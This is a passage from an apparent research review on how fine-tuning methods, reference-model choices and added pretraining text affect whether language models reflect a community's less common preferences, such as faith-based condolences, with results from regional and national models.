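| Tiny Aya Global, then cultural examples | 71.0 | 32.0 | 55.1 |
| Tiny Aya Base, then all examples | 65.4 | 30.0 | 55.1 |
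| Tiny Aya Base, then all examples with markers | 73.4 | 29.0 | 55.1 |

Selecting cultural examples barely changed scores on the cultural benchmarks. NormAd rose by 0.2 points and BLEnD fell by 0.8, while mathematics fell by 5. Sahu and colleagues call the result disappointing and note that earlier studies did better with data that people had written or chosen for the purpose. Markers raised NormAd by 8 points but lowered BLEnD by 1. The two experiments started from different models, so comparing their NormAd gains does not measure how much better markers are than selection.

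The improvement from markers does not fit well with the paper's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data." The markers only identified the kind of text the model was reading and added no text about any culture, yet the model's judgments about social norms improved. That suggests the model had learned more about norms than it was using, as the hidden-response view would predict.

The results on BLEnD fit the corpus view better. Neither experiment supplied many new facts about everyday life outside English-speaking countries, because the examples were translations of English prompts. Translating a question about Thanksgiving into Amharic does not teach a model about Ethiopian holidays. The drops in BLEnD scores are small enough that they may be noise, but there is no sign of improvement.

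### Facts are harder to teach than opinions

A stance on immigration affects the answers to hundreds of questions, so almost every example about immigration helps teach it. Facts about a community's customs are mostly independent of one another. Training a model on the right day for a memorial meal doesn't teach it who should cook the meal, and if that second fact isn't in its training data, the model will have to guess. Tone and idiom probably fall in between, since every sentence a member writes contains some evidence of how the community speaks.

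Existing comparisons give mixed results. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models separately on each of 32 Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets, using at most 30,000 examples from each. They tested cultural knowledge, values and norms separately, and found no feature of the data that predicted success across models, languages and tests. For Mistral in Japanese, for example, datasets with more consistent meaning went with lower scores on a test of cultural knowledge, but in Chinese the corresponding feature went with higher scores on a test of norms.

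With only 9 to 13 datasets per language and many possible correlations, some of these patterns are surely due to chance. Still, the study gives developers little reason to expect data that improves a model's expressed values to also improve its knowledge, so they would have to test each separately.

Training a model to imitate a confident answer about a custom it knows nothing about may also teach it to sound confident about other customs it doesn't know. In a condolence, a plausible error may be worse than a secular reply, because the mourner would have to correct it. Training examples in which the model admits uncertainty or asks about the family's tradition would reduce this risk without teaching the model any facts about the tradition.

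### Whether the additions last

A model can gain new abilities during fine-tuning and then lose them as training continues. Wu and colleagues trained a model with DAPO for 300 steps and tested it on a set of olympiad problems. At step 30, it could solve 13 problems that the starting model couldn't, but could no longer solve 22 that the starting model could. By step 300, those counts were 5 and 61. On two other benchmarks, the model could solve more problems partway through training than it could at the start, but fewer by the end.

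Models lose earlier successes during both SFT and reinforcement learning, according to a study of temporal forgetting by Yuetai Li and colleagues that Wu and colleagues cite. Ordinary chat training also weakened the concern for animals that Seawell and colleagues had added during midtraining. A developer who teaches a model a community's way of consoling people should therefore retest that behavior after every later stage, or keep some of the community's examples in the training data for those stages.

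Early stopping is a simpler precaution. Chen and colleagues found that ending one type of reinforcement learning after 5 passes through the data instead of 20 kept most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy and avoided part of the loss in accuracy at 256 attempts. For preferences, the equivalent would be to stop once the desired reply is common enough, while the model still produces the alternatives.

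### Which gaps fine-tuning closes

Fine-tuning is best at changing how often a model gives a response it can already write well. For example, a model may be able to write a good blessing but rarely offer one to English-speaking Christian mourners who want it. Reinforcement learning can make blessings more common if the reward favors them, and supervised fine-tuning can do the same with fairly few examples. The main risk is overshooting, so that mourners who wanted a secular reply get a blessing instead.

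Fine-tuning can also help a model use knowledge that it has but does not apply, as the markers did for social norms. For this purpose, the form of the training data may matter as much as the amount. A community could provide replies with notes on when and for whom each is appropriate.

Fine-tuning takes more work when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If the pretraining corpus contains almost nothing about a community's mourning customs, the model won't produce correct replies for reinforcement learning to reward, and there will be no reliable way to recognize one during training. SFT can teach the customs through written examples, but the results will depend on how many customs the examples cover. Members of a community with a few dozen important customs could plausibly write enough examples. They probably could not write enough to teach a language in which the model can barely form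 a sentence, so training on a much larger body of ordinary text would make more sense in that case.

Of the gaps in what a model represents, standard fine-tuning is most likely to widen the one in disagreement within a community. A model that gives every Nigerian the most common Nigerian answer may score better on average while serving many Nigerians worse. In *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuning lowered one Qwen model's match with one Nigerian persona from 51.5 to 37.6, even though the model's overall match with the survey improved.

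None of these experiments fully meets the standard set earlier for the procedure view, which was to add something new with few examples and no damage elsewhere. The survey studies used few examples but tested models on the same kinds of questions used in training, and fine-tuning on cultural examples lowered Tiny Aya Global's mathematics score by 5 points. Distillation clearly gave a model new abilities, but it relied on a stronger model that already had them.

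## Changing the reference model during fine-tuning

Besides supplying new examples, a developer can move a model away from its pretrained behavior by weakening the penalty for departing from the reference model, updating the reference model during training, replacing the penalty with a different term, or using no reference model. These changes can let a rare response become common with a smaller reward advantage, but they don't add responses that the model never samples. Researchers have tested them mainly on mathematics, toy problems and general benchmarks, and hardly ever on the preferences of a particular community.

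### A weaker penalty or none

Nguyen and colleagues' estimates showed that reinforcement learning often moves a model very little from its starting point, even without a penalty for moving away.

Part of the explanation is that the model learns from its own samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes an idealized case in which every response has its own parameter. The update to that parameter equals the response's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two types of reply differ in reward by Δ, the log odds of the higher-reward type therefore grow at a rate of 2p(1 − p)Δ, where p is that type's probability. They grow about 13 times more slowly when p is 2 percent than when it is 50 percent, and about 2,500 times more slowly when p is 1 in 10,000. A training run may well end before a rare reply has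 become common, even if no penalty holds the model back.

This dependence on current probability can also make a rare reply rarer even when people like it. Suppose a model answers a grieving user with a secular condolence 60 percent of the time, a faith-based one 20 percent and something unhelpful 20 percent. Either condolence earns a reward of 1, and the unhelpful reply earns 0. Both condolences beat the average reward by the same amount, but training pushes the secular one up three times as hard because it is three times as common. In the idealized case, by the time the unhelpful reply has fallen to 1 percent, the faith-based one has fallen to about 9 percent, although no rater preferred the secular one to it.

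The paper calls such collapse inevitable, even among equally good outcomes. This is slightly too strong, because if every response earned the same reward, none would beat the average and exact updates would change nothing. But real models always produce some bad replies, so this exception doesn't arise in practice. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's frequency, which makes its share proportional to its reward. The two condolences would then end up equally common. On a grid task with several equally good destinations, this method reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The other tests involved generating hypotheses and designing molecules. To use the method for condolences, a developer would first have to sort replies into types to count them, and a type missing from the batch would still not be reinforced.

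A very small penalty has a different effect from no penalty. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) considers rewards of 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest. With no penalty, a model that always repeats one acceptable response scores as well as a model that gives many. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal model is the base model with the unacceptable responses removed and the others in their original proportions. If both condolences are acceptable and the faith-based one made up 2 percent of them in the base model, it still makes up 2 percent in the optimal model.

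A real model usually can't match that distribution exactly, so a small β can lead training to a worse compromise. In Dymetman's toy example, the base model has three acceptable outputs and two unacceptable ones. One candidate model produces acceptable outputs 93 percent of the time and keeps the three close to their original proportions. Another produces acceptable outputs 98 percent of the time but gives a single output 88 percent of the time. The training objective scores the repetitive candidate higher whenever β is below about 0.064, a range that includes the commonly used value of 0.04.

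Dymetman also recommends choosing the desired share of acceptable outputs and calculating β from it. The same calculation could set the share of responses that a community prefers. If only faith-based condolences are rewarded and they start at 2 percent, a β of 0.33 would bring them to about 30 percent, whereas removing the penalty would push them toward 100. But the same β applies to every prompt, so on a prompt where faith-based replies started at 20 percent, they would rise to 84 percent.

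### Resetting the reference model

Another option is to keep the penalty strong but replace the reference model with the current model every so often. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of a response type by exp(Δ/β), and K rounds multiply them by exp(KΔ/β). With Δ/β = 0.8, a single round does little, but the effect accumulates:

| Starting probability | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 12 rounds |
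|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8.5% | 50.5% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 4.3% | 33% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 60% |

A single round with β divided by K has the same optimum as K rounds with resets. Resets can therefore have an advantage over a weaker penalty only when training doesn't reach its optimum.

Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. In their construction, the best response earns a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 1/6. A runner-up earns slightly less and starts at 1/3, and many worthless responses share the remaining half. Training moves probability away from the worthless responses but favors the runner-up because it is already more common. Average reward rises at every step of this phase while the best response almost vanishes, which they call coverage collapse. If the runner-up earns 0.9997, the best response's probability falls below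 1 in 10 billion before average reward can settle within 0.0001 of the maximum.

The calculation uses exact gradients, so the best response can eventually recover. A real training run learns from samples and would almost never sample that response again. A developer who watched only average reward would notice nothing wrong, since the reward lost is at most 0.0003. But if the best response were a faith-based condolence and the runner-up a secular one that people liked marginally less, the model would have stopped offering the faith-based one. The bound weakens quickly as the gap between the two rewards widens, so the danger is greatest when people like both replies about equally.

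A penalty tied to the starting model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty strongly counteracts the collapse only after the best response has nearly disappeared. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round because the model only has to improve a little between resets. In a worked example with rewards of 1 and 0.8 for the top two responses, training with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting every 100 steps cut this to 2,911, and resetting every 10 steps cut it to 520.

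Huang and colleagues also prove that if every round comes close enough to its own optimum, then on most prompts the model keeps giving an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. Even with resets of the reference model, the number of samples in their bounds grows as optimal responses become rarer in the base model. For a type at 1 in 10,000, the bound for their version of PPO is 400 times as large as for a type at 4 percent.

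"Optimal" here means the reply with the highest reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reply that most raters rank lower. Resets can make a small majority decisive. Ten rounds with a β of 0.1 have the same effect as one round with a β of 0.01, so a reply preferred by 51 percent of raters again appears nearly every time. If raters split evenly, a faith-based reply that starts at 2 percent stays there through any number of perfect rounds.

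Some developers already use resets. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), classical PPO compared each model with its previous version, but alignment work almost always uses the initial SFT model as the reference. Huang and colleagues list several exceptions. DeepSeekMath resets its reference when it retrains the reward model, while DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL reset theirs periodically. In another method, the reference is a moving average of the model's parameters, which one can write as

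θ_ref ← (1 − λ)θ_ref + λθ,

where θ stands for the current parameters and λ sets how quickly the reference follows them. The theory fits this practice only loosely. Many recipes take between one and four gradient steps per round, which may be too few to come near each round's optimum, and the full guarantees cover a simplified model with fixed internal features. Most of the practical experience also comes from reasoning tasks, where no group's preferences are at stake.

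### Matching the raters' preferences

Xiao and colleagues change the goal of fine-tuning. In their method, preference matching, the model should give each response as often as people would choose it. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y | x), which is larger for less probable responses and averages to the entropy of the model's output.

For two responses, the derivation is short. Let q be the probability of the first and r₁ and r₂ their rewards. Training maximizes

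q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂ − q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln[q/(1 − q)] = r₁ − r₂. That difference is also the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first response, so q equals the share of raters who prefer it. The reference model has dropped out. The ordinary optimum, by contrast, multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. This is the result for a faith-based reply that starts at 2 percent:

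| Raters who prefer the faith-based reply | Ordinary optimum, β = 1 | Ordinary optimum, β = 0.1 | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3% | 0.04% | 40% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 99% | 70% |

No value of β makes the ordinary optimum match the raters in every row. A large β preserves the reference model's skew, and a small one exaggerates the majority's preferences. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which minority preferences have virtually no influence on the model. They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the logarithmic bonus is the only one that matches preferences. Replacing KL divergence with a related measure of distance doesn't remove the reference model's influence. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but training still moves the model toward the wrong optimum.

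The result for two replies doesn't directly apply to two types of reply. Preference matching gives every acceptable wording a share that depends only on its reward, so a type with more wordings gets more total probability. If there were 100 times as many ways to write a secular condolence as a faith-based one, and people liked both equally, faith-based condolences would make up about 1 percent of replies. An ordinary reference model avoids this problem because it gives each wording a sensible weight.

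Most possible strings of tokens are also meaningless, and the bonus makes the model more likely to produce them. Xiao and colleagues measured this effect using perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 after ordinary RLHF and 2,344 after pure preference matching, which produced unnatural text. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose only from 5.5 to 7.2.

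Their practical version therefore brings the reference model back. It uses preference matching where the reference probability is above a threshold and an ordinary KL penalty where it is below. Keeping improbable text down is the purpose, but a rare and perfectly good reply is also improbable. Suppose the secular condolence is above the threshold and the faith-based one, at 2 percent, is below it. If raters split evenly, the optimum again gives the faith-based reply about 2 percent. (The thresholds they tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, make sense only for single tokens, since a whole reply almost never has so high a probability. The method might therefore still help where religious and secular wording diverge at a fairly probable token.)

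In tests, the practical version reduced the gap between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Some of that reduction could be due to reply length, because the measure compares the total probabilities of two replies. Llama's average reply grew from 108 tokens to 254, close to the longest average in the experiments, so the replies probably became more similar in length. The entropy of the output also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method meant to encourage variety. Because the target was a reward model trained on pooled choices, the experiment can't show whether any group received more of the replies it prefers.

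### Methods with no reference model

DPO rewards a response for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, even if it remains improbable. Suppose training raises the probability of a faith-based condolence from 2 to 10 percent. DPO now gives it a higher implicit reward than the secular one, although the model still writes the secular one nine times as often. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes removing the reference as a natural reaction to this mismatch, since training then depends on the probabilities the model uses to generate text.

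*SimPO* (2024) does this by defining the reward as the average log-probability per token,

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) × ln π(y | x),

where |y| is the length of the response. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

−ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ ),

where γ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out, this makes the ranking by reward agree with the ranking by length-adjusted likelihood, which DPO often fails to do. Here β scales the reward and no longer measures the pull toward another model.

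SimPO's loss can help a rare reply that people like. If raters split evenly between two replies of the same length, the loss is lowest when the model gives both the same probability, however skewed it was at the start. But the loss helps only replies that appear in the comparisons. If all the candidates were secular, it has no term that would raise the probability of a faith-based one. Training also starts from an existing model, so a short run will keep much of that model's skew.

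Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference learning in one stage. Raheja and Pochhi write its loss as

L_SFT(y_w) + λ × L_OR(y_w, y_l).

The L_SFT term trains the model to imitate preferred responses, L_OR raises their odds relative to the rejected ones, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. L_SFT therefore anchors the model to the preferred responses in the dataset. If few of those draw on faith, ORPO replaces the reference model's skew with the dataset's.

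*SimPO* reports that its method consistently outperforms earlier ones, while *RainbowPO* (2024) more cautiously reports that SimPO's authors claim it matches or beats DPO. Overall quality is weak evidence of whether a minority's preferred replies become more common. The nearest evidence is from Bhatia and colleagues' work on contested topics, where SimPO raised the model's support on climate change somewhat more than PPO did. That result covers only one topic and measures the model's stance, not whether any group was happier with its answers.

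### Several reference models at once

A developer could also keep the general reference model and add one that represents a community. *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the objective

E[r(x, y)] − β × Σₖ αₖ KL(π ‖ πₖ),

where πₖ is the k-th reference model and the weights αₖ add up to 1. The exact optimum has the familiar form, except that a weighted geometric mean of the references takes the place of the single one. The paper optimizes a simpler bound instead, which leads to a weighted harmonic mean. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also considers KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(πₖ ‖ π). Adding up several penalties of that kind is equivalent to anchoring the model to an ordinary mixture of the references.

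These choices matter a great deal for rare replies. Suppose the general model gives a faith-based condolence 2 percent of the time, a community's model gives one 60 percent of the time, and the two have equal weight:

| How the references combine | Faith-based share before any reward |
|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 6% |
| Geometric mean | 15% |
| Ordinary mixture | 31% |

With the harmonic or geometric mean, a low probability under one reference lowers the combined probability, so the general model can nearly rule out a reply even when the community's model gives it a high probability. This helps exclude gibberish, since at least one good reference will assign it a low probability, but it works poorly for bringing in replies that only one of the references often produces. The mixture preserves such replies better, but it also preserves the community model's mistakes.

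No one appears to have published a comparison of these averages on a particular community's preferences. Such a test would also need a good community model, which a developer might make by training on new text.

### What the anchor protects

The original reason for the penalty still applies. Raheja and Pochhi describe a common pattern in which the learned reward keeps rising as a model moves away from its reference, while the quality it is meant to measure peaks and then declines. A reward model for condolences may have been trained on few religious ones. If it has learned only that words like "blessing" and "prayer" go with high ratings, a model trained without the penalty could learn to overuse them, producing replies that might count as faith-based but please no one.

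Resets make this kind of drift harder to notice. In the earlier example, twelve rounds raised the probability of a response type from 0.01 percent to 60 percent. No single round moved the model more than 0.08 nats from its current reference, but the final model was about 4.8 nats from the original. A developer who logged only the current penalty would see small, safe-looking steps. If one round taught the model to exploit the reward, the next round's penalty would help preserve the exploit. Also measuring divergence from the original model would reveal the drift and still allow resets.

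Weakening the penalty can also harm abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Dierking and colleagues found that it made models worse at taking a perspective other than their new default. A model that learned to offer everyone a blessing might therefore become worse at consoling an atheist who asked for something else. InstructGPT's developers protected some abilities by mixing in pretraining text during reinforcement learning, and a developer who weakens the penalty could do the same. Raheja and Pochhi also describe hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which learns preferences from a fixed dataset but measures the KL penalty on fresh samples. This constrains what the model actually writes, but it also keeps the model close to the reference model.

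*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* argues that the field has largely overlooked the choice of reference model. InstructGPT used the SFT model as its reference, so the contractors' idea of a good reply affected both where reinforcement learning began and how far it could go. Preference matching removes much of the contractors' influence but gives more to the raters, who may be no more representative.

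With several references, the decision is how to weight them. If a community makes up a tenth of the population and its model is weighted accordingly, the faith-based share would be 3 percent under the geometric mean and 8 percent under the mixture. Members of the community might reasonably object to both numbers, and they might also disagree about whose writing should train their model. With resets, no one makes the decision explicitly. Each new reference results from the previous round's ratings, so a group that took no part in those ratings starts the next round with a model that has already moved toward other people's preferences.

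## Changing what the model has read

New training text can change what the base model has learned, which weakening or replacing the penalty does not do. If that text makes a response type more probable before fine-tuning starts, every later step becomes easier. Raising a type's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 cuts the average number of draws needed to see it from 10,000 to 100 and halves the Δ/β needed to bring it to 50 percent. Several studies have shown that added text can improve a model's knowledge of a country. Far fewer have checked its effect on values, and hardly anyone has tested whether it makes a community's preferred replies more common.

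### Continued pretraining on a community's text

Continued pretraining is usually the cheapest way to change what a model has learned, because the developer starts from a model that someone else paid to train. *NileChat* (El Mekki, Atou and colleagues, 2025) adapted Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic by training it on 98.57 billion words. The training data combined existing text in several languages, mathematics and code with new material for the two countries. The new material included educational pages translated from English, web pages about local foods and festivals, and stories and conversations that a larger model wrote.

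The training took 3,000 GPU hours, and producing the new material took about 4,400. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the total would be about $15,000. Scores on tests of language skill rose fastest over the first 10 billion tokens and leveled off after about 60 billion.

NileChat scored 5.7 for Egypt and 5.9 for Morocco on a test of cultural knowledge, which another language model graded from 0 to 10. The standard chat version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 2.9 and 2.3. Some of the gain may come from fine-tuning, because NileChat's SFT data included questions and answers about local heritage. Gemma 3 4B, a slightly larger general model, scored 7.6 for Egypt with no such adaptation, although the grader was also a Gemma model.

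NileChat's answers to the World Values Survey also moved closer to those of Egyptians and Moroccans on most groups of questions. Religious values were an exception for Morocco, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to make faith-based condolences more common. The measure is also a poor guide to how well a model reflects minority views. It scores each answer by the share of respondents who chose it, so a model that always gives the most common answer gets the highest possible score.

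Continued pretraining doesn't seem to reduce the compute needed to learn cultural knowledge. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, compared existing models adapted to Japanese with models trained on a lot of Japanese from the start. For both kinds, scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the compute used to train on Japanese text, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. Mathematics scores depended on total training in any language, so a developer who starts from an existing model keeps the mathematical ability it already has without having to train for it again.

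If the trend holds for other communities, the first texts a developer adds help the most. But the trend explains only a little over half of the variation among the models (R² = 0.57), and Takase and Honda had to use the text each model generated to estimate how much Japanese it had trained on.

### Repeating the text in midtraining

A developer who is still training a model can add a community's text to midtraining and repeat it. Suppose the community has 50 million tokens of text, which would be 0.00125 percent of a four-trillion-token corpus. Repeated four times in a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens, the text would make up 0.4 percent of that stage, 320 times its share of the corpus. This takes almost no extra compute, because the text replaces other text. But a model eventually memorizes passages it sees too often, so repetition can't make up for a very small collection.

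Nobody has measured how far this would raise the probability of a community's responses. Late additions had a lasting effect in *Alignment Pretraining* but made almost no difference to the most heavily trained model Lu and colleagues tested. A community would also need the model's developer to cooperate, whereas anyone with enough computing power can continue training a model whose weights are public.

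### Community models alongside a general one

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) leaves the general model unchanged and trains a smaller model for each community. Each smaller model is a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with a small set of added weights, and training adjusts only those weights. When a user asks a question, the community models write comments, and the general model summarizes them in one answer. If the user has asked for a particular perspective, the general model instead uses the comment that best fits that perspective. To match a population, the general model can answer once for each comment, and the system averages the probabilities.

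The comments change the general model's answer by changing its prompt, while the model's own probability of giving a faith-based reply stays the same. On average, about 51 percent of the comments were reflected in the final answer. If a community's model offers a blessing 60 percent of the time, a mourner might see it about 30 percent of the time.

The method increased the range of relevant values in the answers by 68.5 percent on average. Its first set of community models, trained mostly on American news and Reddit posts, worked less well for people outside the United States. With those models, the Llama 2 13B base model's answers moved further from Nigerians' survey answers, with the distance rising from 0.274 to 0.296. Adding a model of African culture brought the system's answers 6.7 percent closer to those of Nigerians and Kenyans. That model represented a whole continent, so the result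 is weak evidence about what a model of one community could do.

Simpler methods sometimes work better. On the health questions in *VITAL* (2025), prompting a single model for a range of views beat Modular Pluralism, whose community models left out some relevant views. Modular Pluralism also costs more to run, but it works with a commercial model whose weights are secret, and a developer can add or remove a community without retraining anything else.

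### Changing the filters and training from scratch

Changing a filter is easy, but it affects only models trained on the new corpus, so the main expense is another pretraining run. The benefit depends on how much text the old filter removed. For example, relaxing an educational filter could restore a great deal of text in African American Language but much less in Somali.

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliWeb v1*, combined three public sources into a corpus of about 303 million tokens, for a language with roughly 25 million speakers. The final quality filter kept the 85 percent of documents whose letter sequences most resembled those in longer Somali Wikipedia articles. Removing that filter would add at most 18 percent more documents. (The filter dropped 21 percent of the Wikipedia articles themselves, a larger share than it dropped from either web source, so it may be a poor measure of quality.)

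Training from scratch lets a developer choose the whole corpus, but few languages have enough text for it. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (*MultiSynt/MT*, 2026) tried to make up the shortage by translating about 100 billion tokens of English web pages into 36 languages. The part of this work that used large language models took about 3.1 million GPU hours, roughly 400 times as many as the entire NileChat project.

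They then trained models of about two billion parameters on different corpora, with the same architecture and the same budget of 100 billion tokens. On standard tests in five languages, models trained on the translations scored about 15 percent higher than models trained on native web text. The models trained on native text did better on Norwegian idioms and local knowledge. The two corpora also differed in their sources and filtering, and each model was trained only once, so the 15 percent difference does not measure the effect of translation alone.

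### A corpus that ends in 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of restricting the corpus. The researchers trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, then measured the probability it assigned to short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probability to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, whereas a modern Llama model assigned about equal probability to events from every period. Leaving text out of the corpus made the events described in that text less probable to the model, as the corpus view predicts.

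The restriction also made the model much less capable. Its best version correctly dated and explained only 6.2 percent of the tested events from before its cutoff. On a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, it scored 36 percent, compared with 66 percent for a modern model about half its size. Part of that gap comes from the questions' modern style. After Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the questions in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM scored 40 percent and the modern model 54 percent.

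Luo and colleagues worried that ordinary post-training would bring back modern language and assumptions, so they wrote every response in their fine-tuning data using only words from a historical document and a short list of function words. It is not clear how much this helped. Talkie, another historical model, has a 1930 cutoff and was post-trained with the help of modern AI models. The share of later events it showed some knowledge of rose from 0.3 percent before post-training to 0.9 percent after. Modern values might return more easily than modern facts, but Luo and colleagues did not test for those values.

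Some modern facts, including the existence of the United States Civil Rights Act of 1964, had entered TypewriterLM through the corpus itself. The Act got in because library records can date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, which makes later volumes look older than they are. Removing a kind of text completely is evidently difficult even for a team that makes it a priority.

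Changing the period also does little to widen the range of authors. Nearly 98 percent of the corpus comes from Harvard Library's book collections, which lean toward American publications, and most of the rest is British. TypewriterLM might well offer a mourner a Bible verse more often than a modern model would, though no one appears to have checked. But British or American writers probably wrote most of the descriptions of Indian or Nigerian families in mourning in those books.

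### What regional and national models have achieved

Companies and governments in many countries have built models for their own languages and cultures. Comparing such a model with the one it started from gives a rough idea of what the regional training added. The Japanese scores below come from a question-answering test that Takase and Honda used, and the Indian scores come from a multiple-choice test of customs.

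| Country | Starting model → regional model | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Llama 3.1 8B → Swallow | 30.7 → 58.3 |
| Japan | Qwen2.5 32B (chat version) → ABEJA | 26.8 → 42.5 |
| Japan | Qwen2.5 32B (chat version) → ELYZA | 26.8 → 36.2 |
| Japan | Qwen2.5 32B (base version) → Bakeneko | 35.4 → 32.3 |
| India | Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 |
| India | Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 |
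| India | Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 |
| India | Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 |

The Indian scores come from *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025), which tested six Indian and six global models. The study also placed the models on a map of values based on ten survey questions. Without special prompting, every Indian model was further from the average Indian than the average American was. On 94 questions that divide Indian and American opinion, three of the Indian models leaned significantly toward American answers and none toward Indian ones.

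The small changes in the table are weak evidence because the test has only 46 questions about India. Asking each one 120 times with the options in different orders doesn't make the questions more representative. Agarwal and colleagues also compared each Indian model with the instruction-tuned version of its starting model, so differences in post-training may explain some of the losses.

Even so, the contrast with Japan is striking, and the most likely reason is the amount and kind of training text. The Japanese models went through continued pretraining on Japanese text. According to Agarwal and colleagues, almost every Indian model relied on fine-tuning data that was either translated from English or tiny compared with the original corpus. Their results are therefore good evidence that light regional fine-tuning fails, but weaker evidence that changing the corpus would fail too.

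National models have also done poorly against the strongest general ones. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. GPT-4o answered 88 percent of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 72 percent for HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver. GPT-4o also beat a Thai model by 27 points in Thai. A national model did better only in Chinese, where Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 85 percent to GPT-4o's 82.

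These comparisons mix the effects of the corpus and general ability. HyperClovaX outscored both Qwen2-72B and the French model Mistral-123B by more than 14 points in Korean, but did not beat either in any other language. Korean text apparently helped, but not enough to make up for GPT-4o's other advantages.

### Why regional models keep familiar defaults

Training on translated data is the best-supported explanation for why some regional models are weak. The cleanest test, *WAON* (2025), used two models that match images with text. It trained each on equal numbers of Japanese captions from different sources, with the same filtering and training time. Captions originally written in Japanese led to better results on Japanese cultural tests than captions translated from English, and they mentioned the tested concepts 5 to 12 times as often.

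Often there is no suitable text to translate. *MSQA* (2026), a test of local knowledge in many languages, found direct evidence in English for only 43 of its 913 non-English questions. Still, *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reports that pretraining on translated text and then on a limited amount of native text often worked better than training on native text alone. But models pretrained on translations did worse on tasks that require cultural nuance, such as recognizing toxic language.

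Starting from a foreign base model seems to be a smaller problem. Swallow began as Llama, and its score on the Japanese questions nearly doubled, but Krutrim-2, which an Indian company apparently pretrained from scratch, still leaned toward American opinion. A new model will inherit the old defaults if its corpus is mostly the same web pages. Even text in the local language may not prevent this. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Naous and colleagues in which models built for Arabic still favored Western names and settings.

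Post-training may also restore the usual defaults, since Sahu and colleagues found that common fine-tuning datasets contain much less cultural material than pretraining data. A writing experiment by Agarwal and colleagues fits this explanation. When Sarvam-M suggested text to Indian participants writing about a favorite food or public figure, 92 percent of its first suggestions were not Indian. When a system prompt identified the writer as Indian, the first suggestions were always Indian, but the descriptions were still generic or exotic, such as "spices that tell a story."

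Sarvam-M therefore contained some knowledge that didn't appear in its responses by default. Researchers would need to test a regional model before and after post-training to find out whether the corpus or the post-training was responsible. None of these studies did that. None of them varied only the added text, while keeping a language model's starting point and post-training fixed, and then asked community members which replies they preferred.

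### Communities with little written text

Most methods for changing a corpus assume that the text exists. NileChat's language skills improved fastest over a span of 10 billion tokens, which is about 33 times the size of the whole Somali corpus. Many languages have far less text than Somali. Communities that pass on their customs by word of mouth could record and transcribe conversations, but this is slow. A community that shares a major language with its neighbors has an easier task, because the model only has to learn the community's customs and ways of speaking.

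Synthetic text can fill part of the gap if some model already writes the language well, but El Mekki and colleagues warn that this may not be true of languages such as Berber. Even a model that writes the language well may repeat outsiders' descriptions of the community. They tried to prevent this by giving the model local news, proverbs and 1,200 profiles based on Egyptians' and Moroccans' answers to the World Values Survey.

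The writing model still had to guess how a person with those answers would tell a story or talk to a friend. It produced about 2.25 million such texts, or nearly 1,900 per profile, so any stereotype in its output could recur thousands of times in the training data. El Mekki and colleagues acknowledge that the texts lack humor, sarcasm and things that people know but rarely state. Community members could check a sample before training and remove some of the mistakes, but omissions would be harder to notice.

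### Losing other abilities

Training on new text can damage abilities a model already had. The ABEJA model improved on all three tests of Japanese culture, but its score on mathematics problems in Japanese fell from 76.0 to 32.8 percent. Its score on the same problems in English rose slightly, so it had probably not lost the ability to calculate. The new training may have disrupted how it handled such questions in Japanese.

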